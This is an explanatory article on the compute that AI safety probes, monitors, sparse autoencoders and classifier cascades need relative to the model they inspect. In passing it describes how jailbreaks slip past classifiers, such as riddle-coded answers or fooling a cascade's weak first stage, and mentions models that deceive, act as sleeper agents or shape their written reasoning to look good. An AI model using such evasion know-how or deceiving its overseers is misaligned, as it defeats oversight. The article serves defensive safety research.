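# How much compute AI safety tools need relative to the model they inspect

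## What the safety tools are and how their compute is counted

AI safety tools are programs that developers use to inspect, grade or test an AI model, called the target model. The target is usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Some tools screen its conversations for dangerous requests. Others analyse its internal calculations, score its answers during training, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Most tools are themselves machine-learning models, so they use computing power ("compute") on top of what the target uses.

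Developers keep building larger models for safety tools to inspect. If the tools have to grow at the same pace as the models, safety takes a constant share of the computing budget. If they can stay small, that share shrinks towards zero, and if they have to grow faster, it eventually takes up the whole budget. The answer may well differ between kinds of tool, and it depends on which compute one counts.

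### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a word or part of one. Its parameters are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. To process a token, the model does multiplications and additions in dozens of successive layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. These lists are called activations, and they differ for every token. The length of each list is the model's width.

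Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Each parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and uses about 4N more. The total is about 6N per token, or 6ND for training on D tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends this formula for most purposes. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. It also reproduces an example from the Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land reported, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs.

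N is the number of active parameters. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the idle ones add no FLOPs. The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues advise using a more detailed formula when training is mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more. The same caution applies to a tool that reads very long records of an AI agent's work.

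### Five kinds of tool

A probe is a small classifier trained on the target's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds the results into a single score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used this work in developing the probes it now runs on the public versions of Gemini.

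A monitor is a language model that reads the target's inputs, outputs, actions or reasoning and flags problems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic, which makes Claude, fine-tuned from language models to block information about chemical weapons. One checks the user's input. The other scores Claude's answer token by token and can stop it before it is finished.

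Sparse autoencoders, or feature dictionaries, serve a more exploratory purpose. A single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself. The encoder compares the activation with every entry in a long learned list and keeps only the few that match best. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those few. The entries are called latents, and many of them track something a person can recognise. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. They also found a latent for profanity in a dictionary for the smaller GPT-2, and when they forced it to negative values, GPT-2 swore much less.

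A reward model scores the target's outputs, and training adjusts the target to raise those scores. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices so it can grade far more answers than people could. Developers train targets this way to refuse harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues consider this training the first line of defence against misuse, though not yet a robust one.

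Finally, a red-team model searches for inputs that make the target misbehave. To test their probes, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise a plain request for a cyberattack inside a story, and they used an automated check that the target's reply to the disguised version was harmful. Sharma and colleagues had a model write new attacks to use as training data for the classifiers.

### A worked costing

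The standard measure of a tool's running compute is its overhead, which is that compute as a share of what the target uses on the same traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared four separate classifiers with overheads of 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They gave 0.1% for the probes that use the least compute, but marked this figure as illustrative because Anthropic keeps the target's architecture confidential.

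Suppose the target model has 100 billion active parameters and activations 16,000 numbers wide. By the 2N rule, it uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token.

| Tool (invented example) | Calculation | FLOPs per token | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 2 × 16,000 | 32,000 | 0.000016% |
| Monitor with 8 billion parameters, reading each token once | 2 × 8 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 8% |
| Dictionary with 16 million latents, encoder only | 2 × 16 million × 16,000 | about 5 × 10¹¹ | about 256% |

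The probe's figure is low because the target has already computed the activations. A developer who kept only the text would have to run the target again to recover the activations, which would use the full 2 × 10¹¹ and raise the overhead to 100%.

The overhead is 8% only if the monitor reads each token once. If an agent works in ten steps of equal length and the monitor rereads the whole record after every step, the monitor processes 5.5 times as many tokens as the record contains, and the overhead rises to 44%. Any reasoning the monitor writes before its verdict adds to this. Developers can avoid the rereading by storing the monitor's intermediate results, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for a classifier that follows a conversation as it unfolds.

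The dictionary is surprisingly large. Each latent has its own 16,000 weights in the encoder, so the encoder alone holds 256 billion parameters, more than the target model. The decoder adds little compute, about a million FLOPs with 32 latents active. Gao and colleagues found the same imbalance in training. After they rewrote the other operations to exploit sparsity, the encoder's forward pass was the only dense calculation left, and it made up much of the compute.

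That 256% covers computing every latent, and a detector for one known problem needs far less compute. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) built detectors for Google's Gemma-2-9B that compute only selected latents, 3.8 on average, and combine them with a few logic gates. Accuracy averaged 80.5%, about 1.2 percentage points below classifiers that used all 16,000 or so latents. With 1,000 detectors running at once, the system kept 97–98% of its normal throughput. Computing four latents in the invented target would take 128,000 FLOPs, similar to a probe. This method suits dictionaries in which each latent has its own fixed threshold. It doesn't suit a dictionary like OpenAI's, which keeps the k strongest latents, because finding those requires computing all of them.

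Estimates for a real target model show the same pattern. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) estimates the compute needed to monitor a 32-billion-parameter model on conversations of about 440 tokens. For a whole conversation, the probes needed between 10,000 and 9 million FLOPs, a 4-billion-parameter monitor needed 3.4 × 10¹², and a 7-billion-parameter monitor needed 7.0 × 10¹². The target itself needs roughly 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOPs to process that much text, so the monitors add about 12% and 25%, while each probe adds less than 0.0001%.

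FLOPs alone don't predict running time or memory use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, on a single graphics card, a separate safety classifier of 7 to 9 billion parameters takes 50–90 milliseconds, while a probe that shares the target's pass takes 4 milliseconds. The classifier takes about 12 to 22 times as long, whereas FLOPs alone would suggest a factor of hundreds of thousands. Memory use depends mostly on whether a second model has to be loaded. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter target took 6.5–7.0 gigabytes with probes attached and 22.8 gigabytes with an 8-billion-parameter guard model in front of it. Relative overhead also depends on the target's size. That guard uses about two and a half times as much compute per token as this small target, but it would use only 8% as much as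 the invented target.

### Building, running and research

Safety tools need compute for running, building and research. Building happens once per version and includes generating the tool's training data and training the tool. Research includes everything a team tried on the way to a design that works.

Training a tool and running it can take very different percentages of the compute used to train and run the target, so averaging the two percentages would be meaningless. Suppose the company trained the invented target on 15 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. It then trains the 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens, the number that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. The encoder's forward pass takes about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, and running the target to produce the activations adds 8 × 10²¹. Together that is about 0.3% of the compute used to train the target. Running the finished dictionary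 over all traffic takes 256% of the compute used to run the target.

The compute needed to build the monitor depends on whether the company already has a small model to start from. Fine-tuning an existing 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about half a millionth of the compute used to train the target. Training the small model from scratch on the same 15 trillion tokens as the target would take 8%. Most accounts of safety classifiers reasonably leave out this initial training, because the company made the small model to sell.

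Developers can also spend more compute on training a monitor so that it needs less to run. Cunningham and colleagues point out that they trained their small classifiers on data in proportion to their size, and that longer training would have made them better. If an extra 10²² FLOPs of training let a 4-billion-parameter monitor replace the 8-billion-parameter one in the example, the switch would save 8 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token and offset the extra training after 1.25 trillion tokens. This would reduce total compute for a popular chatbot but increase it for a model that only a few researchers use.

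Research compute is the hardest of the three to see from outside. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe directly on very long prompts, training took 22 times as much compute as on short ones. They searched for designs that would work on long prompts after training only on short ones, partly by automatically testing about 2,500 designs. For their main comparison, they also trained each probe from 100 different random starting points and kept the best. The compute needed to run the chosen probe includes none of this. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving discarded experiments out of a model's training compute too, so the convention treats tools and the models they inspect alike. But a tool's published compute can be a small part of what a safety team used to develop it.

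The compute for building a safety tool is therefore most naturally compared with the target's training compute, the compute for running it with the target's running compute, and the compute for research with the company's research compute. Reward models and red-team models complicate this because they run before the target is released. If a reward model and its target each have N parameters, then for each token of a practice answer the target uses 2N FLOP to write it and 6N to train on it, and the reward model uses another 2N to score it. The reward model therefore adds a quarter to the compute for this stage of training, but it adds nothing to the compute for serving users.

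### The scaling exponent

Everything so far concerns a target of one size. To describe what happens as targets grow, suppose that the compute a tool needs follows a power law:

tool compute = a × (target compute)ᵇ

Here a is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. Dividing both sides by the target's compute gives the tool's share, which is proportional to (target compute)ᵇ⁻¹. The table starts with a tool that uses 1% of the target's compute, then multiplies the target's compute by 100.

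| Exponent | Tool's compute grows | Tool's share becomes |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | not at all | 0.01% |
| b = 0.5 | 10 times | 0.1% |
| b = 1 | 100 times | 1% |
| b = 1.5 | 1,000 times | 10% |

If b = 0, one fixed tool works for targets of every size. If b is between 0 and 1, the tool's compute grows with the target's but falls as a share of it. At b = 1 the share stays constant, and above 1 it rises without limit, so even a tool that starts out using very little compute eventually uses more than the target.

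For a tool of fixed design, b can often be calculated with simple arithmetic. Running a linear probe takes a number of operations equal to twice the target's width. A target's parameter count grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width, so if developers increase depth and width in proportion, width grows as the cube root of the parameter count. The compute needed to run the probe then has an exponent of about one third. Arithmetic can't show, however, whether the probe still catches as much on a larger target. The exponent measures how much compute a tool needs only if the standard stays fixed, for instance the same share of attacks caught at the same rate of false alarms.

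Better engineering can also be mistaken for a low exponent b. Anthropic reports that the classifiers guarding Claude went from 23.7% additional compute to about 1% between one generation and the next, chiefly through a cascade, in which a low-compute detector screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more compute. Claude was changing over the same period, so a plot of the two overheads against the size of the models they guarded would show a steep fall but provide very little evidence about b.

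## Three views on whether the tools must grow with the model

Researchers who disagree about the scaling exponent often have different tools and dangers in mind. Some expect safety tools to need more compute as the models they inspect grow. Others think a small addition to the inspected model's own compute is enough. A third group doubts that compute is what limits the tools. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, have each published arguments for more than one of these positions.

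### The tools must grow

In *The Sweet Lesson* (2025), Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, argues that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute. The title plays on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that general methods that can use more computing power keep overtaking methods built on human expertise. Hoogland lists some safety methods that might scale this way. In debate, AI assistants argue against each other, and a longer debate should make the judge more confident that they are being honest. In AI control, a red team plays the part of a scheming model and a blue team defends against it, and more rounds give a better estimate of how often a real scheme would succeed. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and its estimates should converge on the correct ones as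 it gets more compute.

Hoogland argues that extra compute helps only if a procedure's ideal limit is safe, because compute brings the procedure closer to that limit. A longer debate doesn't help, for example, if a debater can win with arguments too complicated for anyone to check. Hoogland wants theorists to work out which protocols avoid this problem.

All of this concerns what compute can achieve, not how much a larger target model requires. A commenter on the post made a similar distinction about "scalable oversight", a common name for research on methods like debate. The term means extending human-level supervision to systems that surpass humans, which need not be the same as reliably converting compute into alignment.

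A simple formula separates the two claims. Suppose that a tool's error, meaning the share of problems it misses at a fixed rate of false alarms, behaves like this:

error = c × (target compute)ʳ ÷ (tool compute)ˢ

Here c is a constant, r measures how much harder a larger target is to inspect, and s measures how quickly compute improves the tool. The error stays constant if tool compute grows as target compute to the power r/s, so b = r/s. With r = 0.2 and s = 0.4, a target with 100 times the compute needs a tool with 10 times as much. Hoogland asks for methods with a large s, which for a given r are the methods whose compute needs to grow least, because a larger s makes b smaller. Anyone who thinks the tools must grow also has to show that r is above zero.

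One argument that tools must grow with the model is that larger models represent more concepts. If a tool tries to describe all of them but its compute stays fixed, it leaves more of the model undescribed. Hoogland asks which behaviours remain unexplained in the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary fails to reconstruct.

The other argument is that a capable model can act in ways a weaker inspector can't follow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a version of this argument in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He reports that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable, and that the models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending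 against other models. The company considers this crucial because its monitoring, alignment training and security measures can then scale with the capability of the models they guard.

OpenAI doesn't give a scaling exponent. It estimates its current monitoring overhead at roughly 20%, but one estimate isn't enough to determine how the overhead changes as models grow. Scaling with capability is also a weaker requirement than scaling with compute, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. A company that rebuilds its monitor from each new generation of small models makes the monitor more capable without making it larger.

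### A small cost is enough

Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind build probes that reuse computation the target model has already done. Kramár and colleagues point out that screening every conversation with a second language model of similar capability could double the cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead use the "rich representations" that the target model relies on to write good answers.

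If they are right, r could be zero or even negative, because a larger target represents its text better, which also improves the probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found a hint of this when they made detectors by retraining only the final layers of a large model. These detectors did worse than fully retrained classifiers on data like their training set, but equally well on less familiar attacks. They think the larger base model probably helped the detectors generalise. This is only a hint because they didn't repeat the comparison on targets of several sizes.

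A version of the same premise covers models that misbehave on their own. Anthropic's post on probes for sleeper agents (models trained to turn harmful on a particular cue) suggests that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception. If so, its activations would reveal the deception even when its output didn't.

Another premise is that recognising a problem takes less ability than producing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and now one of the Anthropic researchers behind *Constitutional Classifiers++*, defends this as a general principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). For example, spectators can tell who is winning a game they could not play well, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes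 more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Chance alone would produce much of this agreement, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5%.

Leike was arguing that people could check alignment research done by AI, so applying the principle to safety tools is an extension. Leike's own exceptions, where evaluating something is harder than producing it, matter a great deal there. For example, writing your signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is yours. Inputs constructed by an adversary, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), may also be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. If a reviewer can't run a piece of suspicious code to see what it does, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden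 flaw.

The last premise is that almost all traffic is harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful requests make up a negligible share, which gives a cascade this running cost:

cascade overhead = first-stage overhead + f × second-stage overhead

Here f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried their newest cascade on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage, a probe, passed on about 5.5%. If, for illustration, the probe needed 0.1% of the model's compute and the second stage needed 25% on the traffic that reached it, the cascade would need about 1.5% overall.

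This saving, like other engineering gains, needn't change the exponent. If the second-stage classifier has to keep pace with the target, the whole cascade's compute grows at nearly the same rate, from a starting point about 17 times lower. The slope would change only if f kept falling, for instance because probes got better as targets grew. A cascade that takes little compute to run can still include a full language model, as Anthropic's does with a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 as its second stage. Kramár and colleagues pair their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash because they consider language models inherently more robust to unfamiliar inputs.

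People who expect tools to grow can reasonably object that attackers choose which stage of a cascade to attack. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker can get the weak first stage to classify a harmful prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the strong second stage. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The probe builders can reply that using more compute hasn't obviously made systems safer either. Of the four systems that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared, the one with the lowest overhead also had the fewest serious vulnerabilities per attempted attack, although the comparison is not entirely like for like because the systems guarded different versions of Claude.

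### Compute is not the main limit

A tool of any size needs examples to learn from and a way to check its verdicts. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) sets out a plan for training monitors of coding agents, and much of it concerns how to get reliable labels. The cleanest source is a task with a second, forbidden task hidden inside it. The monitor has to catch the agent doing the forbidden task, and a short program confirms whether the agent did it. Apollo says the main blocker is the shortage of such tasks with answers a program can check.

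When no program can check the answer, Apollo uses other monitors to label the records. But labels good enough to train a well-calibrated monitor must come from a monitor that is already well calibrated. Apollo has two ways around this problem. It can give the labelling monitor information that the deployed one won't have, such as the attack strategy behind a record. It can also use far more time and compute for labelling than a deployed monitor could, with many monitors judging each record and software tools verifying the details.

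Apollo's agenda is partly an argument for spending more. Its stated goal is to translate compute into safety, ideally by working out how to spend $10–100 million on extremely good monitors. The bottleneck is ground truth, and Apollo would use compute, among other things, to get more of it. That compute goes into building the monitor, and the amount needed could grow with the target model if more capable agents fail in subtler ways that take more effort to label.

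For deception, more labelling effort may not be enough. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, researchers have to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. An opossum that plays dead deceives only by reflex, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably also following a trigger, without trying to influence what Alice believes. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may only be playing its assigned role. A prompt meant to make a model lie sometimes changes what the model believes, in which case its false statement is honest.

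Smith and colleagues call the lack of unambiguous examples the main obstacle to progress on detecting strategic deception. Two of them, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, also worked on the Gemini probes, where examples are easier to label. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whatever the target model believes, so researchers can write thousands of examples and know the right label for most of them.

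Problems with labels add a term to the earlier formula:

error = F + c × (target compute)ʳ ÷ (tool compute)ˢ

F is the error floor, the error that remains however large the tool's budget becomes. If F is 3% and the developer needs an error of 2%, no amount of compute is enough, and b has no meaning. Researchers can't measure F when labels are as doubtful as those for deception, because they would be comparing the tool's outputs with answers that may be wrong.

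Coverage is a separate difficulty, because researchers can insert only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of. Apollo maintains a library of more than 40 kinds, drawn from real incidents and theoretical worries, and inserts them into records of ordinary coding work. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI observes that "unknown unknowns" appear only once models meet the full range of real-world use. Its researchers therefore have reasoning models search users' reactions for signs that something went wrong, including signs the users didn't notice.

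Finally, safety tools may have less written reasoning to inspect. OpenAI's main bet has been on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki says the company is becoming less able to rely on this. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise, and this creates an incentive to make the reasoning look good. The models have also become much more capable when they answer without writing out any reasoning. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones that its safeguards worked and that its models were aligned. Even so, one of Pachocki's proposed remedies is to scale up the training of monitors that can see the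 model's internals, so the essay also supports larger tools.

This camp's best argument against larger tools is that a bigger monitor trained on faulty labels learns the faults more exactly. It can also tell the probe builders that catching a model that lies on request provides little assurance about one that lies for its own ends. Both groups can reply. Apollo's labelling methods use compute to try to get better labels, and Anthropic pays people to attack its classifiers, which produces cases its own researchers hadn't anticipated. But red-teamers can tell when they have extracted dangerous instructions from a model, whereas nobody can yet tell as surely when a model has deceived them on purpose. Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless, and they see more promise in studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

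### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether the activations already contain the signal. In the easiest case that Smith and colleagues describe, a model has a single internal feature that must activate whenever it deceives, and a probe can read that feature. At the other extreme, they imagine a model that only looks up stored answers in an enormous table. Some of the answers might be lies, but nothing in the lookup process would distinguish them from the rest.

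A chess program is a more realistic case. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, because its search finds those moves, without containing anything that represents "discovered attack". Smith and colleagues doubt that language models work quite like this. If deception did arise this way, though, a probe trained on some examples might miss the rest however much compute it used, and the developer would need an inspector that could understand the behaviour itself. Once researchers have examples of deception they trust, they could test this by training probes on one kind and trying them on others, in increasingly large models.

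The camps also differ on **whether the aim is to detect one thing or to list everything**. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to explain the mixed record of sparse autoencoders. They have lost to simpler methods on questions about a known concept, such as "Does this text mention dogs?", but have done well on questions that ask for concepts nobody has specified in advance, such as "What concepts predict engagement of news headlines?" A detector for one concept can stay tiny as the model grows, but a full inventory has to grow too.

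Some researchers would accept a partial inventory. Hoogland cites work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants an algorithm that explains the most important parts of a model's behaviour first and continues until its compute budget runs out. The exponent then depends on how complete an explanation the developer requires. The two aims are also linked, because nobody can train a probe for an unidentified failure. Searching for unknown failures counts as compute for research, and using the resulting probe counts as compute for running.

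It is also unclear **whether an inspector must match the target's capability**. OpenAI's plan to have models defend against other models suggests it should come close, while Leike's principle suggests it can lag behind. Information can sometimes make up for ability. In one type of attack on Anthropic's older classifiers, the user got Claude to answer in riddles, with everyday words standing for chemicals. A classifier that saw only the answer had little chance of understanding it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues switched to one that also reads the question, and red-teamers then found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt. But the new classifier also used a larger model to check the answers, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added information and how much from the larger model.

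Disguises of this kind also make the target less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in plain language. Under two schemes that broke up the request and disguised the output, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who hides from a weak monitor this way therefore gets worse answers, at least for now. If more capable targets lose less accuracy under such disguises, this protection will shrink, and monitors will have to become more capable to compensate.

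The last question is **whether reported failures are real or come from a small tool budget**. Kramár and colleagues could reduce their probes' failures on very long prompts with either better designs or training on long prompts, which takes more compute. Neither remedy required a larger probe for a larger target. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available training examples, so more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Apollo has its AI agents try new monitoring methods and treats a negative result as uninformative, because the agent may have been too weak to make the method work. Until someone raises the tool's budget and measures again, a failure on a larger target could reflect a high exponent, an error floor or a tool that needed more training.

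## Probes: how far the model's own activations cut the cost

Probes reuse the target model's own activations, so they take very little compute to run. For a fixed probe design, that compute grows only as about the cube root of the target's size. In the most direct measurements so far, from October 2026, the same kind of probe also made fewer errors on larger models. Companies have made large savings by using probes in commercial systems, but a probe usually needs a language model to back it up and often fails on inputs unlike its training data.

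### Training and running a linear probe

A developer starts with conversations that people or a language model have labelled harmful or harmless. The target processes each one, and the developer saves its activations from one or more layers. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a weight for every number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. A fixed formula turns the sum into a probability. This doesn't change the target's parameters. Finally, the developer chooses a threshold, such as the score that only 0.1% of ordinary conversations exceed.

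At run time, the serving software computes the same weighted sum from the target's activations and compares it with the threshold. For a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate 377,000 FLOPs per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) lists larger dimensions for the same model, which would raise the probe estimate to about 670,000. By either estimate, the probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the classifier's compute.

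A probe that has to stop an answer midway must score every token, but each training label describes a whole conversation. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight each token in training by the probe's current score for it. This almost removes the influence of the dangerous answer's harmless opening, but still strongly penalises confident false alarms in the harmless answer. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd token can't trigger a refusal.

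When the probe used both changes and activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded in a test on roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe was almost as good as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a classifier about a third of that size, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions than either classifier.

### How a cascade divides the cost

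With c₁ and c₂ for the costs of the two stages and p for the share of cases passed on, the earlier formula for a cascade's cost becomes:

c₁ + p × c₂

Anthropic's classifiers show how much depends on c₁. The first generation, from 2025, added 23% to the compute for running Claude and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The single classifier that replaced it, which reads the question and the answer together, needed about 50% more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, reduced the compute in two steps.

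In the first step, a small language model screened everything and passed about 10% to a larger one that cost three times as much. Setting c₂ to 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 0.33 of this, or 77%. Compared with the single classifier, the total fell by a factor of 5.4. But a newer second-stage model and more efficient software had already saved a factor of three, which leaves only 1.8 for the cascade itself. (The formula gives 2.3, so some of the published figures are probably rounded.)

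The small model accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute. Even if it had passed on no traffic, running it would have limited the cascade's saving to a factor of three. In the second step, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a probe, which reduced c₁ almost to zero. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the cascade's relative compute fell from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Together, the two steps cut compute about 40-fold.

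| System | Compute relative to first generation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for question and answer | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the first row corresponds to the original 23% overhead, the last row corresponds to about 0.8% of Claude's compute. The final system refuses 0.05% of requests, far below the original system's 0.38%. Its refusal rate is slightly higher than that of the cascade of two language models, which uses more compute. The final system also has the best record of the four under attack, based on more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

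When the probe passes a case on to the language model, the system combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the language model. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, a combination of this kind beat either detector alone. It also beat a combination of two language models, apparently because a probe and a language model make less similar mistakes than two language models do.

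### The size of classifier a probe can replace

Another way to judge a probe is by how much compute a separate classifier needs to match it. In their 2025 study of low-compute monitors, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and classifiers on the same set of about 70,000 prompts to detect requests about biological weapons. A probe that took the highest running average of its token scores did about as well as a classifier using 2% of the target model's compute. When the probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt instead, it did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%.

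Retraining the target's last layer as a classifier worked much better. It matched a separate classifier with a 25% compute overhead while adding only one layer's worth of compute, and retraining up to half of the layers gave no clear further gain. Using either the probe or the retrained layer as the first stage before a full-sized classifier cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

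McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which the model's response could have serious consequences. The probe used activations from one of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B and needed 16,384 FLOPs per token, about a millionth of what a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs. It separated high-stakes from low-stakes conversations about as well as monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

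That comparison averages over all thresholds, and the probe was weaker at the strict thresholds that matter when a false alarm affects a user. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. A cascade of the probe and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor recovered some of the difference. Running the monitor on only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as running it on all of them.

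The probe in one study matched a classifier 2% of the target's size, and the probe in the other matched a monitor 11–17% of the target's size. The tasks differ too much for these results to show a trend. But if probes kept matching classifiers even 2% of the target's size as targets grew, they would replace larger and larger classifiers while their own compute hardly rose.

### Very long prompts

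Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests, also published in January 2026, were nearly as accurate as a language model. Kramár and colleagues report an overall error of 2.64% for their chosen probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, with wide error bars. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

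Their cascade accepts prompts with a probe score below one threshold, flags those above a second, higher threshold and sends the rest to Flash. This gave a lower error than Flash alone with roughly a fiftieth of the compute. By the formula, that corresponds to sending about 2% of prompts to Flash, or somewhat more if those prompts are shorter than average. Kramár and colleagues give the share for their lowest-error setting as 8% in one place and 3% in another.

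Simpler probes failed almost completely when an attack was hidden in a very long prompt, which for Gemini can mean a million tokens:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
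| Probe using the highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Averaging dilutes the evidence in long prompts. Twenty suspicious tokens make up a fifth of a 100-token prompt but only 0.002% of a 900,000-token one. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the tiny weights on hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. Taking the highest score avoids this, because irrelevant tokens can't lower a maximum. However, a long prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score high by accident, which explains the extra false alarms. The design that Kramár and colleagues chose averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window average. This lets a short suspicious passage trigger an alarm while usually preventing a single stray token from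 doing so.

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but required the 22-fold increase in compute mentioned earlier. The main obstacle was memory. For the invented target with activations 16,000 numbers wide, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt would fill 32 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A training set of such prompts doesn't fit in the processors' memory, so the system has to keep moving data in and out. The window design avoids this because its learned weights don't depend on the prompt's length. The probe was trained on 3,175 shorter examples to recognize suspicious passages, and the rule for combining scores extended this to long prompts.

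Changing the probe's design also reduced error far more than retraining it from different random starting points. With a typical starting point, the best design's error was 3.9 percentage points lower than the averaging linear probe's. Choosing the best of 100 starting points typically lowered error by 0.3 points.

### Delays in live systems

A probe can slow a system down even when its FLOPs are negligible, because the software has to copy the activations, run the probe and perhaps hold back the answer until the score is ready. Copying alone takes very little time. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), capturing one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for eight simultaneous requests.

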